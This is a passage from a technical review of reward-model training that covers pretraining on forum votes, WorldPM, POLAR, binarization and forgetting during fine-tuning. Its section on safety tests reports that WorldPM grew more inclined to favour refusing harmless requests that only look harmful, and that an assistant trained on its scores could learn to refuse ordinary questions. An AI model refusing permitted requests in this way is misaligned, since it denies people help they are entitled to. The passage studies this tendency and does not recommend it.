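Researchers could look for the missing differences without guessing what they are. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a text's internal representation into features that people can often interpret. Across seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of the preferences. Running the same analysis on Stack Exchange pairs and Arena votes could show where the two differ. A more direct test would ask the same people to judge both forum answers and AI responses, which would separate the effect of changing the judges from the effect of changing the setting.

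### Choosing the best of 256 responses

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the votes-only models could pick good responses. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant wrote 256 responses to each request in two benchmarks, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. At different stages of training, the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter reward models each selected the response they scored highest, and an AI judge evaluated the selections. With this many candidates, a reward model must rarely overrate bad responses, because a single one with an inflated score can be selected over all the others.

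On both benchmarks, the picks grew shorter as training went on, and the larger model picked shorter responses than the smaller one. The results otherwise differed:

| Benchmark | Effect of more votes | Comparison of model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | Better results up to about 10 million pairs | The larger model is clearly better, with or without style control |
| AlpacaEval | The larger model peaks at about 0.6 million pairs | The larger model is clearly better only after style control |

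The same assistant produced the candidates in both cases, but the best amount of training differed by a factor of about 17. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judges' instructions. Arena Hard's judge is told to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the responses, and consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. AlpacaEval's judge is told to pick the output that is best from a human perspective and explain the choice briefly. Without style control, the AlpacaEval judge's verdicts closely tracked response length.

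This fits with WorldPM learning to favor concise and accurate responses, which one judge rewarded more than the other. But the benchmarks use different requests, so the judges' instructions may not explain the whole gap. Giving both judges the same responses and swapping their instructions would show whether they do. Since both judges are AI models, the results don't show which responses people would have preferred.

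### More caution about harmless requests

A good reward model should prefer a refusal when a request is harmful and a useful answer when it only looks harmful, as with a question about weapons in a video game. RM-Bench tests these two cases separately. With more votes, WorldPM's loss on harmful requests fell and then leveled off. On harmless requests that look harmful, the loss rose late in training, which means the model increasingly favored refusing them.

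The other safety tests gave mixed results. On RewardBench's safety section, the smallest model kept improving, while the two larger ones leveled off above 90% accuracy. On RMB's harmlessness test, the loss fell for the smallest model, leveled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. RMB includes both harmful and harmless requests, so growing caution about the harmless ones may explain part of the largest model's rise in loss.

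Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's scores may reflect real risks, since an answer about weapons in a game could contain knowledge that applies to real ones. They did not test this. The fading preference for length may also have contributed, because refusals tend to be shorter than full answers. Whatever the cause, an assistant trained on these scores could learn to refuse ordinary questions. Bai and colleagues' early assistants had become too cautious because they were trained on comparisons specifically about harm. WorldPM shows that a similar problem can develop in a reward model trained on forum votes.

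### Similar gains without any votes

Anyone can download Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the largest of the votes-only models, and repeat the tests on it. Repeating the training at three sizes is much more expensive, and no independent team appears to have published a replication. The closest later work examines whether a reward model needs votes to benefit from more data.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses come from the same language model. Each training example has two responses by one model and a third by another, all to the same request. The reward model learns to give the matching pair a higher score. Nobody has to judge which response is better, so developers can generate as many examples as their computing resources allow.

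POLAR's loss on held-out examples also followed a power law. Across five sizes from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, it was proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size cut the loss by about 9%. So loss can also scale smoothly without training on votes. But Dou and colleagues measured this loss on the same task that POLAR trained on, whereas WorldPM's losses fell on tests quite unlike its training data, which is stronger evidence that it learned something useful about quality.

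After fine-tuning on human rankings, POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned version of WorldPM's largest model by an average of 5.8 percentage points at predicting preferences. This does not show that votes are worse training data, because POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference response, which in one of the tests was the best response available. Dou and colleagues tested the other reward models with and without the reference and reported the better result, but those models had not been trained with references.

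In a separate experiment, Dou and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by training an assistant with different versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter reward model. The assistant averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training, and 57.6 after training with an ordinary reward model that skipped the first stage. Adding references raised the average to 59.5, and also adding the first stage, which uses no votes or human labels, raised it to 62.6.

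*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* trains reward models on an even simpler source, the beginnings and endings of web documents, with no human labels. It reports that training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text steadily improved results on both versions of RewardBench, for starting models of several families and sizes. WorldPM used about 30 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many.

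Some of WorldPM's improvement might therefore come from practice at scoring text in general, not from the voters' opinions. A researcher could measure how much the votes matter by comparing two copies of the same network trained on the same Stack Exchange questions. One copy would learn from the votes, and the other would learn to tell each question's own answers from answers to other questions.

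## How much does training on votes first improve later training on human comparisons?

To measure the effect of training on votes first, researchers fine-tune two copies of a network on the same human comparisons, after training only one of them on votes. The two main experiments, by Anthropic in 2021 and the Qwen team in 2025, both found a benefit that was largest when the comparison dataset was small.

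### Anthropic's seven fine-tuning tasks

Askell and colleagues used networks of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They put copies of each through PMP on Stack Exchange, Reddit, Wikipedia or a mixture of the three, and kept one copy that skipped PMP. They then fine-tuned all the copies on seven datasets:

- The summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, split into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing.
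- HellaSwag, a test of common sense that describes an event and asks which continuation is the most sensible. Each pair contained the right continuation and a randomly chosen wrong one.
- Five sets of moral judgments from a collection called Ethics. Four have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. The fifth asks which of two similar situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

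None of these datasets contains conversations between a user and an assistant. Bai and colleagues later reported results on dialogue, but all of their reward models had gone through PMP, so those results don't show how much PMP helped.

PMP raised the 52-billion-parameter network's average accuracy over the seven datasets, whichever source the PMP data came from. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP significantly improved networks above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large networks still benefited, but less. PMP helped most with fewer than about 10,000 pairs, though it often also raised the final accuracy.

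Askell and colleagues showed these gains in charts but did not give the averages as numbers. They did report gains of 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000, but those come from adding binarization to PMP, not from PMP itself.

Even an exact average would be hard to interpret because accuracy is scored differently across the datasets. In three of the Ethics sets, the questions come in groups, and a network gets credit for a group only if it answers every question correctly, so a modest improvement can look large. For example, if a group has four questions and the errors are independent, raising accuracy on single questions from 80% to 85% would raise the group score from 41% to 52%.

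The gain depends on training the network on the comparisons, not just on more forum text. When Askell and colleagues trained a network only to imitate the winning texts, it did about as well as one that had skipped the extra stage.

PMP on different sources may have much the same effect on a reward model, at least for judging summaries. Askell and colleagues combined two summary reward models, one with PMP on Reddit and one with PMP on Stack Exchange, and gained only about half a percent in accuracy. Combining them should have helped more if the models had learned different things from PMP.

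How well a network predicted votes also did not reliably indicate how much it would benefit later. The 52-billion-parameter network's loss on held-out votes departed from the trend set by the smaller networks, and Askell and colleagues did not know why. That network still gained significantly more from PMP than the smaller ones did.

### Human text against model text

Askell and colleagues also tested the variant of PMP in which the better text in every pair is written by a human on Reddit and the worse one is a language model's imitation. Training on these pairs worked significantly better than training on ordinary Reddit pairs for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries. On the Ethics sets, it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

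They suspected that the advantage came from model-written text in the fine-tuning data. Language models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries, but none of the Ethics material.

This makes the HellaSwag result less impressive than it looks. A network that has learned to score human writing above machine writing can pick the right continuation without being any better at common-sense reasoning. Scoring human writing higher is of little use to a reward model for a current assistant, which usually compares two machine-written responses.

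*LLUMI* (2026) describes a system that writes supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. Its developers first fine-tuned a language model on comments selected by their net votes. They then applied DPO to 4,390 pairs based on votes, some of which compared a popular human comment with the model's own reply. A final round of DPO used human evaluations. As in PMP, training on votes came before training on human judgments, but the developers used the votes to train the model that writes the replies instead of a reward model.

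### WorldPM's three second stages

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, with and without WorldPM's stage of 15 million vote pairs. They used three datasets for the second stage:

- HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons. Its annotators rated responses on five qualities, and Wang and colleagues used only the helpfulness ratings.
- UltraFeedback has four responses to each question. Taking two separate pairs per question gave about 100,000 comparisons.
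- The third is a mixture from a project called RLHFlow. Wang and colleagues give its size as about 800,000 pairs, although the name of the file they link to says 80K.

The tests also differed from Anthropic's. Askell and colleagues tested each network on held-out examples from the dataset used for fine-tuning. This measured how quickly the network learned that task. Wang and colleagues used separate benchmarks, which is closer to how a developer uses a reward model and shows whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of requests and responses.

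These are some of the results for the 72-billion-parameter model, with style control. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy in percent without WorldPM and the second is the accuracy with it:

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Python programs (PPE) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
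| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

More votes had not improved WorldPM's predictions of people's opinions before fine-tuning, but the Arena result shows that the vote stage still made the model a better starting point for learning those opinions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned useful general features, which fine-tuning then adapted to the new judges.

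The published tables cover 18 such accuracy tests for each model and dataset. Simple averages over all 18 give these results:

| Second dataset | 7 billion: average accuracy | 7 billion: tests that got worse | 72 billion: average accuracy | 72 billion: tests that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 75.8 → 78.5 | 3 | 78.0 → 81.3 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.7 → 77.8 | 4 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 5 |
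| RLHFlow | 78.6 → 79.9 | 1 | 82.0 → 82.3 | 7 |

For the larger model, the average gain falls from 3.3 points with HelpSteer2 to 1.4 with UltraFeedback and 0.3 with RLHFlow. For the smaller model, it falls from 2.6 with HelpSteer2 to 1.2 with UltraFeedback and is about the same with RLHFlow. Wang and colleagues report that the larger model gained more than the smaller one on questions with checkable answers. This was true with HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, but with RLHFlow the smaller model gained about twice as much as the larger one.

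The averages also give a rough idea of how many comparisons the vote stage can replace. The larger model averaged 81.3% with WorldPM and the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, and 79.6% with UltraFeedback's 100,000 pairs and no WorldPM. The 81.3% is within a point of the 82.0% it reached with RLHFlow alone. This suggests that a team with a few thousand good comparisons can gain much by starting with a model trained on votes. It doesn't mean that votes can replace 93,000 comparisons of the same kind, because the datasets differ in quality and subject as well as size.

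### Percentages, points and declines

The percentages that Wang and colleagues print beside their results are relative gains. On the mathematics test from PPE, accuracy rose from 69.94% to 77.17%, an increase of 7.2 percentage points, which they report as a gain of 10.33%. In their summary, they write that many important tests improved by more than 5%, which is also relative, but the gains of "4% to 8%" they give there for a trained assistant are in percentage points.

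Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of about a point in either direction are weak evidence. The published accuracies on RM-Bench's chat test are all multiples of 1/258, which suggests that it has 258 pairs. With RLHFlow, the larger model's accuracy on that test fell from 85.7% to 84.5%, a difference of three pairs.

With UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, the larger model's average scores fell slightly on both the tests of planted flaws and the safety tests, which is harder to dismiss than a drop on a single test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the safety results may be connected to WorldPM's growing caution about harmless requests.

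The results on planted flaws may have a different cause. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored about 90% on both OffsetBias and RM-Bench's chat test. After fine-tuning, the larger model scored between 79% and 85% on the chat test, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning therefore undid part of what the model had learned from votes. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easily disrupted, so the final accuracy is close to what the fine-tuning data alone would produce.

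Style control also made the gains smaller. Without it, training on votes first raised the OffsetBias score of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 from 63.8% to 82.4%, a gain of 18.6 points, compared with 7.7 points with style control. On RM-Bench's chat test, the gain was 13.2 points without style control and 3.9 with it. Much of the vote stage's benefit on these tests therefore came from making the reward model less easily misled by length and formatting.

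The relevant figure depends on how a developer plans to use the scores. Style control fits its correction to a test's labels, so it is a way to analyze a reward model and is not normally part of the reward. An assistant in training receives the uncorrected scores, including any bias towards long responses, so the larger gains may be more relevant for training an assistant.

### How human are the human comparisons?

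Wang and colleagues call all three second-stage datasets human preference data, but only HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed written guidelines, clearly qualifies. UltraFeedback is usually described as a collection of GPT-4's ratings. If that is right, its results show that votes help a reward model learn GPT-4's judgments, but not whether they help it learn people's.

The RLHFlow mixture may include SHP's Reddit votes. If it does, the model without WorldPM also learned from votes, though not in a separate first stage. The experiment would then compare training on many votes with training on fewer, and could underestimate what votes contribute.

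This also makes it harder to explain why the gains shrink. HelpSteer2 is both the smallest of the three datasets and the one whose labels most clearly come from humans, so WorldPM's experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of who judged the responses. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains with RLHFlow to that dataset's size and quality. Anthropic's result supports the explanation based on size, because Askell and colleagues used different amounts of the same data and found that PMP helped less at 5,000 pairs than at 500. Fine-tuning WorldPM on 7,000 pairs sampled from each dataset would show how much the other differences matter.

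### How many votes are enough?

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the 72-billion-parameter model saved after 5 million, 10 million and 15 million vote pairs. They compared these with a model that had not been trained on votes, using HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback for the second stage.

Training first on 5 million pairs already produced substantial gains. Accuracy on PPE's checkable questions kept improving fairly steadily with more votes. Agreement with Arena voters and results on the two assistant benchmarks fluctuated much more, although models trained on more votes generally did better.

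Later gains should be smaller if each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. Going from 5 million pairs to 15 million is only about one and a half doublings, whereas reaching 5 million takes many. The experiment didn't test any amount between zero and 5 million pairs, so it can't show where the benefit begins. Anthropic's Reddit set had only 1.1 million pairs and still improved fine-tuning, which suggests that a developer may not need many millions, though the tasks were quite different.

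### From a better reward model to a better assistant

Higher accuracy is useful mainly if it leads to better responses. Wang and colleagues first tested whether it does with best-of-N sampling. Qwen assistants with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters each wrote 64 responses to every request in Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, and the fine-tuned reward model of the same size picked one.

The models with WorldPM usually picked better responses, according to the AI judges. On Arena Hard, WorldPM raised the smaller model's score from 65.9 to 70.3 with fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 and from 72.4 to 74.6 with fine-tuning on RLHFlow. The larger model already scored around 90 and gained about a point or less. Counting results with and without style control, 22 of the 24 comparisons favored WorldPM. The two exceptions were on AlpacaEval with fine-tuning on RLHFlow, where the smaller model's score fell from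 53.2 to 51.0 without the length correction and the larger model's fell from 57.0 to 55.6 with it.

The more demanding test used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's private preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one not. They then used each one to compute rewards for training QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the assistant write several responses to each request. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. So only the relative scores within a group matter, as in best-of-N sampling.

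| Benchmark | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (in-house) | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Instruction following (in-house) | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| Creative writing (in-house) | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics (in-house) | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| Open questions (in-house) | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 | 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 | 0.1 |

Scores rose by 4 to 8 points on three of the five in-house benchmarks and by only 1 to 2 points on the other two. On MT-Bench, another public benchmark, the score rose from 8.56 to 8.62. The public benchmarks had less room for improvement because the assistant trained without WorldPM already scored above 90 on two of them.

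This is the most direct evidence that votes can improve an assistant, but it has weaknesses. Outsiders can't inspect the in-house benchmarks or the preference data. The benchmarks follow Arena Hard's method, which relies on an AI judge, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, although reinforcement learning results can vary noticeably from run to run.

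How useful the gains are also depends on the task. Fine-tuning results improved most on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules now provide highly accurate rewards for mathematics and code, which makes reward models less necessary there. They expect reward models to remain indispensable for subjective qualities, where they think better ways of collecting judgments matter more than additional votes. This makes the gain in creative writing particularly interesting, because no program can check whether a story is good.

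### Evidence from another laboratory

Dou and colleagues later used the public WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback as one of five existing reward models to compare with POLAR. Each reward model trained four assistants with PPO. WorldPM gave the best average of the five every time, with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model second. These are the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Assistant | Before this training | With Skywork 27B | With WorldPM 72B |
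|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

The comparison shows that a reward model trained first on votes can work well with assistants from several families. It can't show how much the votes contributed, because WorldPM was also by far the largest of the five and had different fine-tuning data. A fair test would need the same 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback without first being trained on votes. The comparison is also not fully independent, because three people worked on both WorldPM and POLAR.

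Dou and colleagues tested POLAR without its first training stage, which uses no votes. Reward models that skipped the stage remained competitive at predicting people's preferences but were clearly worse at training an assistant. This suggests that measuring accuracy alone can miss the benefit of a first training stage, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy is an incomplete guide to the results of reinforcement learning.

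If the same holds for votes, WorldPM's accuracy tables could understate the benefit of the first stage, and the 0.3-point gain with RLHFlow might correspond to a larger improvement in an assistant. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only with the private data, so their results don't settle this.

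## When does training on votes get in the way of human comparisons?

Voters and labelers sometimes rank the same kinds of response differently, so training on human comparisons has to undo part of what a reward model learned from votes. Suppose Stack Exchange voters usually prefer a terse answer with working code, while the labelers in the second stage prefer a patient explanation. After training on votes, the model might score the terse answer 3 points higher. A human comparison that favors the explanation then produces a loss of 3.05. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that was not trained on votes and scored both answers equally.

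Fine-tuning corrects such errors quickly on the pairs it trains on, because confident mistakes cause the largest updates. But 500 human comparisons cover only a small part of what the network learned from millions of votes, and it still applies the rest to new responses.

Askell and colleagues described this as having to "unscramble" the existing ratings. They arrived at the idea after running PMP on two versions of the same data, one with ranked pairs and one with binarized pairs. The binarized pairs typically gave better results after fine-tuning. This surprised some of them, because a reward model is meant to rank texts, so ranked pairs looked like the better preparation.

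### Binarization on one pair

Take the two lists of computer parts from the earlier Reddit example, where list A got 40 upvotes and list B got 6. Ranked training raises the score of A above the score of B. Binarization replaces that pair with two others:

> GOOD:A should score above BAD:A
>
> BAD:B should score above GOOD:B

The loss is the same as before, applied to each new pair. If d(X) is the score of text X with the label GOOD minus its score with the label BAD, the two losses are:

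> log(1 + exp(−d(A))) and log(1 + exp(d(B)))

Training therefore makes d(A) positive and d(B) negative, but it never compares A with B. Adding 10 to both of A's scores wouldn't change either loss, so the data doesn't determine which of the two texts scores higher overall. To match the labels, the network still has to learn what distinguishes texts like A from texts like B, for example whether the parts fit the budget and work together. Fine-tuning can then use those features to learn whatever ranking the labelers prefer.

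Labeling each answer separately as GOOD or BAD loses some information. A decent answer is labeled GOOD if it was compared with a poor answer and BAD if it was compared with an excellent one, and its text doesn't show which. The best output for a middling answer is therefore a d(X) close to zero. Ranked pairs avoid this problem because each pair contains both texts.

Binarized PMP beat ranked PMP by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The shrinking lead fits the idea of unscrambling, since more human comparisons leave less of the old ranking in place. But the results varied considerably between datasets, and two details of the setup may have favored binarization.

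Four of the seven fine-tuning datasets consisted of yes-or-no moral judgments. Askell and colleagues turned each judgment into two copies of the same text, one with the right label and one with the wrong label, which is almost the form of a binarized pair. Part of the binarized networks' advantage could therefore come from practice with the format. Binarization also doubles the number of pairs, so if the ranked and binarized networks each went through their data once, as the description of PMP suggests, the binarized ones got twice as many updates.

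### A test with 676 symbols

To test the unscrambling explanation on its own, Askell and colleagues invented a task in which they could control how much two rankings disagreed. They put all 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, from AA to ZZ, in a random order. Each text was one pair repeated several times. If AC came before PQ in the order, a text of repeated ACs counted as better than one of repeated PQs.

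This order was the target for fine-tuning and played the part of the human comparisons. For the first stage, they made four other rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. The percentages below are the averages to expect from random swaps, not measurements from the experiment:

| Swaps | Symbols moved from their place | Pairs still in the target order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 98% |
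| 40 | 11% | 93% |
| 160 | 38% | 77% |
| 640 | 85% | 55% |

They trained one network on each ranking, then fine-tuned all four on the target and tested them on held-out pairs. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more fine-tuning pairs the network needed to reach a given accuracy. Past some threshold, the first stage was worse than skipping it. A ranking with 640 swaps still agrees with the target slightly more often than chance, so a first stage can do harm without teaching the opposite of what labelers want. Harm can occur when the network has learned many confident scores that have little to do with the new task.

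A fifth network learned from binarized data, which labeled symbols in the first half of the target order GOOD and those in the second half BAD. It then learned the target about as efficiently as a network that had started from a ranking scrambled with 40 swaps, which Askell and colleagues call "moderately scrambled".

That is better than expected, given how little information the labels contain. Half of all pairs have one symbol from each class, and the labels contain no information about the order within a class. A network that ordered the mixed pairs correctly and guessed the others would get 75% right, close to the 77% for the ranking with 160 swaps. Missing information therefore seems to do less damage than false information.

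The comparison favored the two-class data, however, because those labels came from the target ranking. A developer who binarizes votes has to start from the voters' ranking, with all its disagreements. A fairer test would have binarized each scrambled ranking and compared the result with the unbinarized version. The experiment shows that correct two-class labels work better than a badly wrong ranking, but not that binarizing a wrong ranking corrects its errors.

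Nothing about a symbol such as AC reveals its position, so the network has to memorize and later correct each symbol separately. Text answers, however, share features such as relevance and clarity, so one human comparison can correct the scores of many similar answers at once. These shared features could also make conflicts worse. Random swaps disagree with the target in no particular direction, but voters and labelers may disagree consistently about something like length, which affects nearly every pair.

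The experiment makes unscrambling a credible mechanism, but it doesn't show how much unscrambling happens after training on votes. Rosset's judges agreed with the votes on 79.1% of pairs, which is close to the figure for 160 swaps. However, those pairs were unusually clear, and the threshold for memorized symbols may not be the same for text, so this similarity doesn't reliably place real votes on the scale of swaps.

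### When the comparison loss needed help

Askell and colleagues ran into another failure that binarization did not prevent. With the comparison loss alone, PMP helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but with more of them the network fell behind one that had skipped PMP. They fixed this by adding a second loss:

> total loss = λ × comparison loss + μ × imitation loss

The comparison loss is the usual one. The imitation loss is the ordinary language-modeling loss on the whole of the better text in the pair, including the question. It falls as the network gives higher probability to each token of that text. The constants λ and μ set the weights of the two losses.

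They tried four first stages and used both losses for fine-tuning every time:

| First stage | λ | μ | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PMP | – | – | Baseline |
| Comparison loss only | 1 | 0 | Better than the baseline with few pairs, worse with more |
| Imitation loss only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
| Both losses | 1 | 1 | Consistently better than the baseline |

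The published example used PMP on Reddit, followed by fine-tuning on summaries or HellaSwag. Askell and colleagues saw similar results with all their other datasets. Neither loss was very useful by itself.

Binarized pairs were the default in all their PMP experiments, so the network trained on the comparison loss alone had presumably never learned a fixed ranking of texts. It still ended up worse than a network with no PMP, which means that something other than unscrambling can go wrong. (Binarization also changes what the imitation loss does. In the pair where BAD:B ranks higher, the text to imitate is the worse answer with its correct label, so the network practices predicting poor answers too.)

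Askell and colleagues hypothesize that the comparison loss alone tends to teach trivial features, such as a text's length or how often certain tokens appear, which help to predict votes but help little with a new task. If they are right, training the network to predict the text as well would force it to keep more meaningful features. Binarization gives both texts in a pair the same length, but the network can still use length as a shortcut by learning to match GOOD to long texts.

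WorldPM's early reliance on length fits this hypothesis, but Askell and colleagues did not report a direct test of it, and there is another plausible explanation. The comparison loss does not train the network to predict text, so the network may lose some of what it learned about language in pretraining. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of models trained in successive rounds, warns that each round can erode what earlier ones established. It cites experiments in which language models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined with further instruction tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point predicted how much it forgot. The imitation loss would presumably keep that divergence smaller.

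Both explanations could be true, and researchers could test for each by examining the network between the training stages. The shortcut should make the network's scores depend heavily on length and word frequency, while forgetting should make the network worse at predicting ordinary text.

### What WorldPM means by "binary"

Wang and colleagues write that binary preference modeling outperformed ranked modeling in the 2021 experiments, and that they keep to the binary approach. But they describe training the network directly on pairs ordered by net votes, which Askell and colleagues called ranked training. Wang and colleagues' description of the training includes no GOOD or BAD labels and no imitation loss.

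The two teams probably meant different things by "binary". In its model card for WorldPM-72B, Qwen describes preference modeling as having "only binary signals (indicating which response is preferred)". Every comparison pair is binary in this sense, because one of two responses wins, whereas in the 2021 sense data is binary only if each text belongs to one of two classes.

The released model fits this reading. In the card's example, it scores two replies to a request for sleep tips, without labels attached. A short list of sensible habits gets 0.63, and a careless reply that suggests taking some pills gets −1.64. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap predicts a 91% chance that a person would prefer the list.

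The code that Qwen published with the model doesn't settle the question. It defines a small network on top of the language model that produces one number per text, which would work with either kind of training. Its built-in loss for a single score is a squared error on one text at a time, rather than the comparison loss that Wang and colleagues describe. The squared error is apparently left over from the library's standard classifier. A training script would show whether they added labels to the texts, but the model file doesn't include one.

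If the description is accurate, WorldPM used the combination that the 2021 results would have ruled out, ranked pairs with no imitation loss. Yet training on votes first still raised average accuracy on all three second-stage datasets. There are several possible reasons:

- The second stage was closer to the first. HelpSteer2 and the other datasets contain answers to requests, as Stack Exchange does, while Anthropic's networks moved on to summaries, event descriptions and moral judgments. A closer match leaves less to unscramble, and Askell and colleagues themselves wrote that the best PMP data would closely resemble the final comparisons.
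- WorldPM may have trained long enough to get past the shortcuts. Its reliance on length faded only gradually, and it saw far more pairs than Anthropic's Reddit set contained.
- The updates were less noisy. Wang and colleagues averaged each update over 10,000 pairs, compared with 512 in Anthropic's PMP. In their own trials with the number of updates held fixed, larger batches gave better results up to 40,000 pairs, although those runs also saw more data.
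- Qwen2.5 was a stronger starting point than Anthropic's 2021 networks, so it may have had better features to attach the votes to.

The model card's argument is closest to the second of these points. Simple cues aren't enough to predict most of the labels in a large and difficult dataset, so a network trained to predict them eventually has to learn something more general, even from one noisy bit per pair. This would explain why the imitation loss mattered less for WorldPM, though the networks that showed the failure in 2021 may also have improved with more data.

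These results don't show that ranked pairs are the better choice, because Wang and colleagues compared WorldPM only with models that weren't trained on votes. Binarization or an imitation loss might have increased its gains. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same votes in four ways, with ranked or binarized pairs and with or without the imitation loss, would answer the question using a fraction of the original project's compute.

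### What fine-tuning takes away

Interference also works in the other direction, because human comparisons can erase something useful that the network learned from votes. The clearest case is the drop from around 90% on RM-Bench's chat test of planted errors. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning, in percent and without style control:

| Second dataset | 7 billion, no votes | 7 billion, votes first | 72 billion, no votes | 72 billion, votes first |
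|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 57.4 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| RLHFlow | 57.0 | 66.7 | 77.1 | 75.6 |

The smaller model kept an advantage of 9 to 13 points from the votes in spotting these errors, but the larger model kept none. The larger model's deficits amount to four test pairs at most, too few to show that the votes did harm. It may have needed the votes less, since fine-tuning alone already took it above 70%.

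Style seems to be part of what changed. With style control, the larger model's accuracy after both stages was 6 to 9 points higher than in the table, so length and formatting were making its scores less accurate. The larger model did much better on OffsetBias, where it still scored 82% to 86% without style control.

Fine-tuning is meant to make a reward model forget some of what it learned from votes. If labelers want longer explanations than Stack Exchange voters did, the model should stop scoring answers by the voters' preference. But no labeler wants it to get worse at detecting factual errors. Wang and colleagues' procedure couldn't distinguish between these two kinds of forgetting, because they chose the final version of each model by its loss on held-out pairs from the second dataset. A version that could no longer detect errors would have been chosen as long as it predicted those labels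 best. A developer could also test each version on planted flaws and stop training before accuracy drops too far.

A more extreme case comes from robotics, where *FLoRA* (2025) calls the problem "catastrophic reward forgetting". The researchers took a reward model that had learned to reward a robot for closing a drawer and fine-tuned it on a small number of preferences about how the robot should move. Afterwards, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and a robot trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. The model had overfitted to the new preferences and lost much of what it had learned about the original task. Datasets of such preferences often have a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons, about the size at which votes help language reward models most.

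Forgetting in language models looks milder. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and then on its helpfulness comparisons. DPO implies a reward for each response, based on how much more probable training has made that response, so it needs no separate reward model. After harmlessness training, the more helpful response had the higher reward only 38.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. Helpfulness training raised this to 57.8%, while the less harmful response's average reward margin over the more harmful one fell by about 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707.

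With other kinds of preference, the later training stage preserved or even improved what the model had learned in the earlier one. How much a model forgets therefore depends on which preferences it learns first and how strongly they conflict with the later ones. Both stages in these experiments used preference data of similar size and kind, so the figures can't be applied to a model that was first trained on millions of votes.

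## Should votes and human comparisons be used in sequence, mixed, or kept apart?

Developers with access to both kinds of data have used them in three ways. Some train on votes first and human comparisons afterwards, others shuffle everything into one training set, and a third group uses few or no forum votes. Few have published the test that would justify their choice, which is to repeat the same training with the votes moved or removed.

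### Votes first, then human comparisons

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained all their dialogue reward models first with ordinary pretraining, then with preference model pretraining (PMP) on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on crowdworkers' comparisons. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, to a tenth of the pretraining rate for PMP and a hundredth of it for the human comparisons. In each phase they trained on the data only once, to limit overfitting.

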